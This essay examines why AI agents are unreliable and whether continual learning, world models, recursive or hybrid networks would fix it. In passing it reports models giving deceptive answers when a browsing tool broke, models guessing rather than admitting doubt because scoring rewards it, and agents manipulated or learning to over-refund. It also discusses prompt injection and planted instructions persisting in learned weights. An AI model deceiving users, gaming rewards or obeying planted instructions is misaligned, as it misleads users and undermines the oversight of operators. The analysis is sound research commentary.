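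Databases once had a similar weakness, known as SQL injection, in which text typed by a user could run as a command. Developers solved it with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate so that the database can never treat it as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. In his view, training models to prioritise instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the system can do.

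This is an expert's judgement, not a proof, but of all the proposed causes, this one most clearly lies in the architecture. Training can reduce the risk, and attacks succeeded much less often against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol, but a security boundary has to stop every attack.

It is less clear that a new network would help. Other kinds of language model also read everything as one stream, so a replacement would need some way to keep rules and documents apart. Separating them wouldn't work as well as it does for databases, because an agent has to act on what people write to it. The agent should change what it does if a customer adds "I meant the blue one", but not if she adds "and refund my neighbour too". That depends on what the customer has the right to decide, which a separate channel for emails wouldn't settle.

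### Causes outside the model

Sometimes the agent doesn't have the information it needs. If a customer has two recent orders and nothing shows which one she means, an agent that chooses without asking will be right half the time, whatever its architecture. Kalai and colleagues leave this sort of error out of their theory. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles, with nothing in the question or the answer to show the mistake.

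Vague requests can also make the other causes worse. Peng and colleagues note that when a prompt is ambiguous, the model's most likely tokens have similar probabilities, so it is more likely to pick a wrong one. Similar probabilities also let tiny rounding differences change the answer. And a test that marks answers only as right or wrong gives a model no credit for asking what the user meant, so training for high scores discourages it from clarifying the request.

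People, like agents, do worse when they lack knowledge of an organisation. METR's outside contractor, for example, was far slower than the code's own maintainers. A shop's staff may know that a supplier often sends the wrong size, but an agent can't look this up if nobody has written it down.

Tools can fail in ways that no model could overcome. If a payment times out and the shop's system has no way to check whether the money went through, the agent can't find out by reasoning. How it responds still depends on its training. When their browsing tool was broken, for instance, GPT-5 gave far fewer deceptive responses than o3.

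### Sorting the causes

The table sorts the causes by where they mainly arise. The judgements are rough, because several causes can contribute to the same failure.

| Cause | Where it arises | Is a new network needed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0 | Serving | No: new serving software removed it | Strong: a direct experiment |
| False statements about rare facts | Training | No: any model that closely fits its training text has the problem before later training | Strong for pretraining, where there is a proof |
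| Guessing instead of admitting doubt | Training | No: a change in rewards should reduce it | Good: a proof about scoring, plus large gains between similar models |
| Too little computation before each token | Architecture | Rarely: intermediate steps and tools get round most of it | Proofs, but under idealised assumptions |
| Instructions and data in one stream | Architecture | Possibly, if the network could enforce a boundary | Expert judgement |
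| Vague goals, missing knowledge and failing tools | Environment | No, though training affects whether the agent asks for help or reports the fault | Clear in simple cases, but nobody has measured its share of failures |

This suggests that unreliability has several causes and that one new network would not remove them all. Better serving software would not stop a model from guessing, and separating instructions from data inside the network would not clarify which order a customer meant. But the table omits a widely cited weakness. A model's weights stay fixed after release, so an agent can repeat a mistake the day after someone corrects it.

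## Would models that keep learning after release be more reliable?

A new employee at the shop makes far fewer mistakes in her tenth week than in her first, because by then she knows the suppliers, the regular customers and the exceptions nobody wrote down. The refund agent has the same weights in its tenth week as in its first. Anything it seems to remember is text that the harness puts in its prompt. With continual learning, the model itself would keep improving from experience without losing what it already knew.

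Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, calls continual learning a "huge bottleneck". He thinks large companies hold back from using language models because it is hard to get normal, humanlike work out of them, not because managers are stodgy. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools with them for his Dwarkesh Podcast.

In a December 2025 essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that AI companies pay to train skills into models in advance, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might need. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. That seems too sharp a choice, because advance training could still help a model that learns on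 the job, just as knowing Excel helps a new accountant who has yet to learn her firm's habits.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Kellogg (2025) quotes a passage from the same interview in which Sutskever says that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little but is a great, eager student. While Patel complains that models don't keep what they learn, Sutskever thinks they learn too little from each example. If Sutskever is right, letting the weights change won't be enough. A person may learn from one or two cases that a supplier's sizes run small, but a model would need hundreds, and a shop may not have that many.

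The usual reply is that long prompts and written memory can do the same job. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sceptical than Patel. He writes that once he has figured out how to make AI do something, "it's done". On that view, a person can do the learning once and write the result into the agent's instructions.

Patel himself doesn't expect a sudden leap. In the December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he compares continual learning to learning from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 could do this to some extent in 2020, and the ability is still improving. He expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

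### Notes, searchable memory and changed weights

Suppose one supplier's jackets run a size small. A customer complains that her medium is too tight, and the agent sends her another medium, which is just as tight. A manager then tells the agent to send a large whenever a customer says a medium from this supplier is too tight. There are three places to keep the correction.

- *Notes in the prompt.* The harness adds the manager's sentence to every later prompt. This works from the next customer on, and staff can read the note and delete it when the supplier fixes its labels. But if the shop collects thousands of notes, the model has to pick out the right one each time. It may also read a note and not follow it.
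- *Searchable memory.* The harness stores any number of notes and fetches those that seem relevant. If a customer writes only "I can't do up the zip", she mentions neither the supplier nor the size, so the search may miss the note.
- *Changed weights.* Further training makes the model itself more likely to choose the larger jacket, with nothing to look up. In principle it could also teach judgement that staff can't put into words, such as how to tell a real sizing problem from a change of mind. But a single correction is thin evidence, and the model might start sending larger sizes from every supplier. When the labels change, there is no line to delete.

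A test for banking agents gives a rough idea of how much the right text can help. *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses τ-Banking to study whether agents with fixed weights can learn from feedback. τ-Banking is an extension of τ-bench with 97 tasks in which the bank's policy is not in the agent's prompt. The published success rates of leading models were about 25% on single attempts. When researchers put the documents needed for each task into the prompt, the best models reached only about 40%.

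So giving the agent the right documents prevented about a fifth of the failures. A model that had memorised the bank's policy perfectly might do no better, since it would have the same information. To prevent more failures, updating its weights after release would have to improve how it applies the policy, and developers can also train that before release.

### Learning while reading

Most of the new designs use test-time training, in which a model goes on training while people use it. In the simplest version, next-token prediction continues on whatever the model reads. The loss ℓ is high if the model gave the actual next token a low probability, and after each token the software changes the weights *W* a little:

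*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − *η*∇ℓₜ(*W*ₜ₋₁)

The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights the opposite way. *η* sets the size of the step. By the end of a long document, the weights hold a compressed version of it.

#### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, leave most of the network alone and train only a small memory network attached to it. The model turns each token into a key and a value, and the memory *M* learns to return the value when it receives the key. Its loss is the squared distance between the value it returns and the right one. The update has two steps:

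*S*ₜ = *η*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*ₜ∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ)*M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ

The gradient measures surprise. It is large when the memory's answer was far off, so unexpected text changes the memory most. The *η* term carries some of the previous surprise forward, because the sentences after a surprising one are often worth keeping too. The *α* term makes old content fade. The model sets the strength of all three effects separately for each token.

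For example, suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0 and should be 1. With *θ* at 0.25 and the other two terms at 0, the memory moves to 0.5 after the first exposure to the fact and to 0.75 after the second. The surprise halves with each repetition.

#### Hope

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transformer has only two speeds of memory. Attention takes in each new token immediately, while the layers that store general knowledge never change after training. The paper's model, Hope, puts a chain of memory blocks between these extremes. One block might update every few hundred tokens and another every many thousands, each using the gradients accumulated since its last update. Fast blocks adapt quickly but also forget quickly. Slower blocks keep more, so they may still hold what a fast block has lost and can pass it back. Hope combines this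 chain with a version of Titans that learns how to change itself.

#### End-to-end training

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses an almost ordinary transformer whose attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens. After every thousand tokens, the software updates some of the layers in the last quarter of the network. Each updated block also has a second layer that never changes, to protect what the model learned in its original training.

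The main novelty is in that original training. Developers normally train a model to predict well without further updates, even if test-time training will later change it. Tandon and colleagues also run the updates during the original training and score the model on how well it predicts after them, so it learns weights that are a good starting point for later updates.

#### Sparse memory fine-tuning

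Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, aim at changes that last. They replace one layer of a transformer with a million memory slots, of which each token uses only 128. To teach the model a fact, they train only the slots that this fact uses and other text rarely does. A slot's score is its share of the lookups for the new text, multiplied by

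log((*B* + 1)/(*b* + 1))

where *B* is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample and *b* is how many of them used the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that all of them used scores 0, however often the new fact uses it. The multiplier for a slot that only ten batches used is about 4.5. For single facts, training the 500 slots with the highest scores was enough.

### What the experiments tested

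| Design | Largest language model | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million weights | Find an item hidden in 16,000 tokens | Mamba2, a recurrent network | 95–98% found, against 0–5% |
| Hope | 8 billion | Sort short texts as new categories keep arriving | The same model with examples in its prompt, and other methods | Highest accuracy |
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion | Predict the text of books, up to 128,000 tokens | A transformer with full attention | Slightly better predictions, 2.7 times as fast at full length |
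| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | Learn 1,000 facts one after another | Full fine-tuning and LoRA | Score on other questions fell by 11%, against 89% and 71% |

None of these experiments gave an agent tools and a job to do repeatedly. Hope's experiments came closest to the shop's work, because one dataset consists of questions to a bank, such as how to reset a card's PIN, which the model sorts into 77 types. But sorting a message is only the first step in dealing with it.

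The Titans results should be treated with some caution. On a test that requires combining facts scattered through very long documents, a small Titans model beat both GPT-4 and a Llama model that used retrieval and had about 70 times as many weights. But Behrouz and colleagues had fine-tuned Titans for the test and apparently had not fine-tuned GPT-4 or the Llama model. *Titans Revisited* (2025) also reports that the results were hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

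End-to-end training is weak at retaining details, which matters a lot for a refund agent. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of text, full attention found it 99% of the time and their model 6% of the time. The model's 8,000-token window covers about 6% of that text, and at shorter lengths the success rate also roughly matched the window's share. So the model seems to have found the passkey only when it was still in the window. Its changed weights had kept the gist of the text but lost the detail. An agent that retains a customer's general complaint but not her order number would still have to look the number up.

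The same paper gives some evidence that the next advance need not be architectural. With the updates switched off, its slightly modified network predicted text almost exactly as well as an ordinary transformer (a loss of 2.825 against 2.827). The gain came from the training, and Tandon and colleagues describe their approach as continual learning "rather than architecture design". This fits the broad version of the argument for a leap better than the narrow one. For now, the training is slow. At the short text lengths that account for most training compute, it took 3.4 times as long as training a transformer with full attention.

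### Whether the learning lasts

Test-time training of this kind mostly helps a model with one long text. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al.) notes that what a model learns this way "does not persist once the current context is removed". *ATLAS* (2025), a related design, also describes no skill that lasts after the memory is cleared. If the shop's software cleared the memory after each conversation, the model would have lost Monday's lesson about the jackets by Tuesday. Hope's slower blocks are an attempt to make what the model learns last longer.

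The shop could never clear the memory. Tandon and colleagues mention earlier work on a robot arm in which training without resets brought a much larger improvement. But in the shop, one customer's messages would then affect how the agent treats the next customer.

Sparse memory fine-tuning does make permanent changes, but it causes much less forgetting than full fine-tuning or LoRA. After learning the new facts, the model lost about 90% of its score on the other questions with full fine-tuning, 70% with LoRA and 10% with sparse updates. Part of the difference could have come from the sparse method's different optimiser, but it still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one.

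*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models, so developers don't have to start again. It found that sparse updates caused little forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught the model little and made it much worse at solving school mathematics problems.

Both studies taught models facts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural way to supply facts today. They hope for agents that get better at coding with experience, a case where it's less clear what the agent would retrieve. They leave such agents and larger models to future work.

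### Tests of learning on the job

Several benchmarks now give agents a series of related jobs. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists tests of software repair, database queries, demand forecasting and predicting world events from news released in chronological order. It also introduces a test in which an agent carries out a series of machine-learning research projects, each on a fixed budget.

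The largest continual-learning test with published scores may be *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles and have five levels each. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best system cleared 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks.

These scores are low, and the totals show no sign that the system improved with experience. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing any level it reached would clear about 47% of the levels and finish about 25% of the tasks, which is very close to the actual result. Later levels may be harder, though, which would hide some learning.

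A better test compares the same agent with and without experience from earlier tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) does this with five series of 100 subtasks. After each subtask, the agent gets feedback and can write or revise a "skill", which is know-how it stores for later subtasks. The benchmark then compares agents that work through the series in order with agents that do each subtask separately.

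*The Agent's First Day* (2026) simulates 50 changing workplaces and records success day by day. When an agent's history gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary. This is practical, but a summary can drop small exceptions that a human colleague would remember.

In these two benchmarks and in *Learning on the Job*, agents keep their experience as text or stored skills, not as new weights. The experiments with changing weights don't involve agents. So neither line of research has tested whether an agent with changing weights repeats fewer mistakes than the same agent with good notes.

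The usual measures of reliability also need adjusting for an agent that learns. Suppose the agent gets the jackets wrong twice and then right three times, and never makes the mistake again. Its success rate over the five attempts is 60%, which gives an outcome consistency of 0.04. That is almost the worst possible score, even though the agent has become dependable. Researchers would need to consider the order of the failures as well as their number.

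### What changing weights could cost

Forgetting is the best-measured drawback, but the experiments measured it with factual questions and similar tests. A shop would worry more about an agent that became less careful about its refund limit after learning about jackets. Something similar happened between model versions with GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI caught the problem in tests before release. If the weights change after release, the model that customers deal with is no longer the one that was tested.

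An agent can also learn the wrong lesson. Customers like generous refunds, so an agent that trains on their ratings may learn to pay out too readily. Employees once talked Anthropic's shop agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and they were presumably pleased with the sale. Planted instructions would also become more dangerous, because their effect could outlast the conversation in which the agent read them. Staff can delete a bad note in seconds, but to remove a bad lesson from the weights, they might have to restore an earlier copy of the model and lose everything it had learned since. Sparse updates could make bad lessons easier to remove if engineers kept a record of which slots each lesson changed.

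Frequent updates would also be hard to check. If a model trained every night and each update had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault within a year would be about 97%. Testing each new version would catch some faults. But to be 95% confident that an agent fails at fewer than one refund in 1,000, the shop would need about 3,000 test refunds with no failures, and it would have to repeat them after every nightly update. If each shop's agent learned separately, no shop could rely on another's tests.

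A developer could reduce this cost by collecting corrections from many shops, training on them together and testing the result once before releasing it to everyone. Companies already produce new models in much the same way, but less often. This approach would be safer than nightly learning but slower, so the manager who corrected the agent on Monday would still need a written note to get the right jacket sent on Tuesday.

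## Could world models or other new architectures do better?

An agent that learned from its mistakes would still choose its next action the way language models do now, by writing a likely continuation of its prompt. Yann LeCun wants to replace that step. Besides objecting to compounding errors, he argues that an agent has to predict the results of its actions, and that language models don't learn how one event causes another. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build systems that do learn cause and effect.

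### How a world model plans

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, especially after an action. LeCun described his design in a 2022 position paper. In the abstract, which Benzon reposted in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun asks how machines could plan over several time spans and learn as efficiently as people and animals. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) outlines the resulting planning loop. The world model predicts the outcome of each candidate series of actions, and a separate module scores those outcomes. The agent then carries out only the first action of the best-scoring series, observes the result and plans again.

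Suppose the refund agent's payment times out. With a good world model, the agent could predict that sending the money again might pay the customer twice, while checking the payment log first would do no harm. Such predictions are most useful where errors can't be undone, because the agent can discard a bad plan before acting on it.

LeCun's preferred kind of world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It works in four steps.

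1. *Encode.* A network *E* turns an observation *x*, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. *Predict.* A second network *P* takes this embedding and a proposed action *a*, and outputs a prediction of the next embedding.
3. *Compare.* During training, the software encodes what actually happened next and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap ‖*P*(*E*(*x*ₜ), *a*ₜ) − *E*(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖.
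4. *Plan.* The user supplies an image of the goal. The software encodes it and searches for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to it.

The planner compares only embeddings, as *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) points out, so the system never has to produce a picture of the future. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) explain the advantage using the leaves on a tree. A model that predicts every pixel has to predict how each leaf will move, which nobody can do, whereas an embedding can omit the leaves.

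Training could produce an encoder that gives every image the same numbers, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Developers prevent this "collapse" by adding a term to the loss or by comparing predictions with the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that avoid collapse but still leave out physical facts that the planner needs.

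### What the robots could do

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2's encoder, which has about a billion weights, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's recorded movements. The software took 16 seconds to choose each movement. It tried 800 random candidates, kept the best, drew new candidates around those and repeated this for ten rounds.

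They tested it on robot arms in two labs that had contributed nothing to the training data. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task. Octo is a model that learned to imitate recorded robot movements and does not plan.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a given position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
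| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These results are impressive for a model trained on so little robot data, but they are also rough. V-JEPA 2 succeeded at placing the box much more often than at grasping it in a separate test, even though placing a box requires grasping it first. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked.

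The pick-and-place results depended on the researchers supplying two images besides the final goal, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that with only the final image, the same kind of planner succeeded 0% of the time. An arm that starts to the left of a cup has to go right to fetch it before moving it left. Going right makes the scene look less like the goal, so a planner that looks only a few steps ahead never does it.

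The paper adds a second world model that predicts in longer time steps. It plans a rough route to the goal, and the detailed planner then aims for the first predicted stop on that route. Success from a single image rose to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box. When the researchers supplied the intermediate image by hand, both planners reached 80%, so the original model could already predict the movements well enough but had difficulty with planning. π0.5, a robot model that follows written instructions and makes no explicit predictions, succeeded 68% of the time with the cup and 36% with the box.

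#### Repeated runs

This is also one of the few studies of a new design that repeated each task. The researchers ran 27 combinations of start and goal five times each. With two levels of planning, the robot succeeded all five times on 15 combinations (a pass^5 of 56%), failed all five times on six and had mixed results on six. Its average success rate was 67%. If every combination had had that same chance of success, pass^5 would have been about 13%.

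By the Princeton formula, its outcome consistency was about 0.86, near the top of the range for the language agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested. But the planner without the second level scored a perfect 1, because it succeeded every time on two combinations and failed every time on the other 25. Because the researchers used the same start and goal in all five runs, the result is weak evidence of how the robot would cope with change.

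#### Scale and brittleness

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such models grow. Their largest predictor has 8 billion weights, and they used 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, over 100 times as much as V-JEPA 2. Prediction error fell so smoothly with added computing that they could forecast the error of the two largest models from the smaller ones. From a single goal image, the largest model succeeded at 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts, compared with 60%, 30% and 21% for the model half its size.

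So scale helps, but it may not help for much longer. Zholus and colleagues say the error is close to the floor that their current data and training allow. They lowered that floor by changing the training. At first, they trained the model on its own predictions only two steps ahead, and larger models were often no better than smaller ones at reaching round an obstacle. When they extended this to ten steps in the final stage of training and used sharper images, larger models became clearly better. The two-level planner reached its 70% with only about 130 hours of robot data. The tests differ too much for a fair comparison, but the results are weak evidence that planning in stages matters more than size.

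LeCun's company has published little so far. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. At that time, it had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive expected to need about a year to make something usable in real products. In September, Michael Rabbat, a V-JEPA 2 co-author now at AMI Labs, said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch article.

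LeCun has also co-written papers with academic researchers, including two that appeared in May 2026. One introduced *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a shared platform for testing world models under controlled changes. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports some of the results. In a simulated task where an agent had to push an object into position, one model succeeded about 51% of the time under normal conditions, 12% when the agent changed colour and 6% when the background did. Dividing the last two rates by the normal rate, as in the Princeton study, gives robustness scores of 0.24 and 0.12. Language agents scored between 0.76 and 0.96 on reworded requests. A new colour and a new wording aren't equivalent, but both should be irrelevant to the task.

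The other paper proves that a kind of JEPA can recover the true variables behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed. The proof requires these variables to follow a bell curve and the training data to cover the possible situations evenly. Tech Times describes an experiment with a simulated two-joint arm. The model's embeddings explained about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles when the data covered all positions evenly, but never more than 50% when the data came from goal-directed movements.

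*H-JEPA* (2026) trains a world model with several levels of prediction together. It plans better than a model with a single level, but has yet to control a physical robot. In September 2026, World Labs, a company led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, introduced Atlas, a world model unrelated to the memory design of the same name. Unlike JEPA, Atlas generates the images themselves, up to a minute of video at a time. World Labs presents it as a tool for creative work, simulation and robotics, and has reported no results on agents that do office jobs.

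### From robots to offices

None of these experiments involved a task like handling a refund, and an office lacks much of what makes the method work for a robot arm.

One difficulty is specifying the goal, because V-JEPA 2 needs an image of the finished task. A shop can't supply one for a refund, because it doesn't know in advance which order the customer means. Assran and colleagues accept that words would often be a more natural way to state a goal, and suggest connecting world models to language models.

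Embeddings could also be a poor fit for records. They are useful to a robot because they drop detail, but refunds of $80 and $800 differ by a single character. If the encoder drops that character as irrelevant, the planner will get nearly identical embeddings for the two outcomes. Training could presumably teach an encoder to keep such details, but the robot experiments don't test this.

The data would also differ, because a shop's records come from staff who were trying to get refunds right and aren't an even sample of everything that could happen. If the result with the simulated arm carries over, a world model trained on these records could learn a distorted picture. For instance, it would have seen very few double payments, which are what it most needs to predict.

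Some predictions about office work don't need a learned model. A shop can copy its database, run the proposed action on the copy and see exactly what changes. It is much harder to predict how a customer will react, or whether a supplier's system will accept an order cancellation.

#### Whether language models already have world models

Critics of LeCun reply that language models pick up partial world models from text. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. So a network that only predicts the next token can build a model of what the tokens describe.

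Such a model can still be badly wrong. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes in New York. The transformers gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map these directions implied contained roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell to 67%. The transformers were accurate on average but not robust, the pattern that worries users of agents.

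A language model can also do the planning in words. A group led by researchers at Ohio State University had GPT-4o describe what would happen after each possible click on a website and then choose the click with the best predicted result. This worked better than choosing a click directly. It needed no new network, and a harness could do the same for refunds by asking the model, before each payment, what could go wrong. It is unclear whether the model's predictions are good enough, but unlike V-JEPA 2, it at least has some knowledge of refunds.

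JEPA isn't a new network in the strict sense either, since V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA are both built from transformers. They differ from language models in what they predict and in how the software uses those predictions. Like language models, they feed their own predictions back in as input, so errors accumulate, which Assran and colleagues list as a limitation. World models therefore fit the broad version of the argument for a leap but give the narrow version little support.

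### Small networks that refine their answers

Another proposal is to let a network go over its answer many times before submitting it. A reasoning model does something similar by writing out intermediate steps, but a recurrent reasoning model does most of its computation on internal numbers that it never turns into words.

The Tiny Recursive Model is the simplest example. It holds the question *x*, a current answer *y* and a block of working numbers *z*. One small network *f* first updates the working numbers several times and then uses them to revise the answer:

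*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*)

*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*)

The cycle then repeats with the revised answer. Training scores the answer after each cycle, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has. Because the network has only about 7 million weights, each cycle takes little compute, and it can run many of them.

The first was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Sapient, a Singapore company, published in June 2025. It has 27 million weights and two modules based loosely on the brain, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. After each round of computation, the model produces an answer and a score that determines whether it stops or runs another round.

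Both models attracted attention for their results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid. Sapient reported that HRM solved 41% of the public puzzles in the first version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on hidden puzzles. It scored 32% on the first version and 2% on the harder second version, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The Tiny Recursive Model later scored about 45% on the first version and 8% on the second, as ARC Prize reported when it gave the model its top paper award for 2025.

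#### What did the work in HRM

ARC Prize also tested which components of HRM mattered. It replaced the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, even though it hadn't been tuned for the task. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

The loop around the network mattered far more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with many passes but allowed only one in the test still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one pass.

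ARC Prize found that HRM's training data also contributed a lot to its score. HRM trained on the worked examples from the puzzles it would be tested on, though not on the puzzles' answers. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from its training, its score on the public set fell only from 41% to 31%. The model also identifies each puzzle by a code it learned in training, so it can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. A refund agent with the same restriction couldn't handle a new customer without more training.

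The audit shows how easily people can credit an architecture for gains that came from something else. If Sapient had compared HRM with a standard transformer trained in the usual way, with a single pass, HRM would have looked about twice as good, and its two-module design would have seemed the obvious reason. Only a test that changed one part at a time could show that the modules added little. The loop would count as a leap in the broad sense, but it isn't new. ARC Prize compares it to the 2018 Universal Transformer.

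Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt about the smaller model in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*. Its official score comes from solving many rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote, and they attribute a good part of its performance to this. An agent can't easily do the same, because a customer's complaint, for example, can't be rotated or recoloured to make equivalent copies.

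The same confusion is likely with agents. If a company releases a new network together with more training data, longer reasoning and a better harness, a rise in pass^k won't show which change caused it. The study of two-level planning is a good example of how to avoid this problem. It kept the detailed world model and its training data the same and, in simulated tasks, also checked that a single-level model of similar size did no better.

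Nobody has yet shown that recurrent models make agents more reliable. More passes could help with problems that need a lot of computation before each answer, but models can already do much of that computation by writing out intermediate steps. ARC-AGI puzzles are also very unlike messy real-world settings, since each one includes everything the solver needs and has one right answer.

### State-space and hybrid models

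A transformer's memory of a conversation grows with every token. A network with 32 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token needs about 131 kilobytes per token, or 13 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens. It also has to search through all of this memory each time it produces a new token.

A state-space model replaces this growing record with a state *h* of fixed size. In simplified form, it updates the state after each token and reads its output from it:

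*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ*h*ₜ

Here *A* sets how much of the old state survives, *B* sets how much of the new token enters, and *C* sets what the network reads out. In Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, these settings depend on the token, so the network can keep an order number and let a greeting fade. The state stays the same size whether the network has processed a hundred tokens or a million.

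The drawback is that the network has to keep or discard information before it's clear what will be needed. If *A* stays at 0.9 while the model reads the rest of a customer's email, a detail from 50 tokens earlier keeps only about 0.5% of its original weight. Attention avoids this by keeping everything and searching for the relevant part when a question comes up. This is consistent with Mamba2 doing much worse than Titans at finding items hidden in long texts.

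Hybrid models are designed to get both benefits by keeping attention in a few layers. In 2024, AI21 Labs chose to use attention in one layer out of eight for its Jamba models. At that ratio, the 13 gigabytes in the example shrink to about 1.6, and the remaining attention layers can still look up an exact order number.

These gains in speed and memory don't automatically make an agent more dependable. A more efficient model can read a customer's whole history where a less efficient one might work from a summary, which should prevent some mistakes. But it can still guess which order she means, and a longer history may also contain more of its own earlier errors. In the most relevant evidence so far, Qwen3-Next, a hybrid, did better than larger attention-only models in Sinha and colleagues' test of running totals. The models also differed in their training, so the result doesn't show how much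 the architecture contributed. To find out, researchers would have to train a hybrid and a transformer on the same data and run both repeatedly on the same agent tasks.

Some JEPA research also focuses on efficiency. In December 2025, LeCun and several engineers who later joined AMI Labs published VL-JEPA, which handles images and text. LeMagIT reports that the model matched the best models of similar size and needed almost two thirds fewer decoding operations.

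### Rules and proof checkers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than 20 years that neural networks are good at cases that resemble their training data but unreliable at applying a rule to every case. For example, a line of code that tests whether a parcel arrived no more than 14 days ago works for any order, but a network that learned the rule from examples may fail on an order that looks unusual. To fill what he sees as a basic gap, Marcus wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine networks with explicit rules, variables and stored facts.

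He also says the tools that language models now use, such as code interpreters, partly vindicate his position. By that standard, most current agents are already somewhat neurosymbolic, and so is a harness that checks a refund's date in code. This makes his case more plausible but less distinctive, because much of it overlaps with the view that better engineering will suffice.

Formal mathematics offers the strongest evidence for the approach. Proofs written in the language Lean are precise enough for a program to check every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a neural network to suggest steps and Lean to reject the invalid ones, and it learns from the proofs that pass. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into formal language,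 and some solutions took up to three days.

The network's errors then waste time but don't make the result wrong, as with the automatic checks in the Bun rewrite. If 999 of 1,000 attempted proofs are wrong, Lean rejects all 999 and accepts the correct one. None of the other proposals provides such a guarantee.

The guarantee covers only what someone has stated formally. For example, the proofs of the JEPA theorem were checked in Lean, which confirms that the conclusion follows from the conditions. Lean can't confirm that a robot's training data meet those conditions, and in the experiment with the goal-seeking arm, the data did not.

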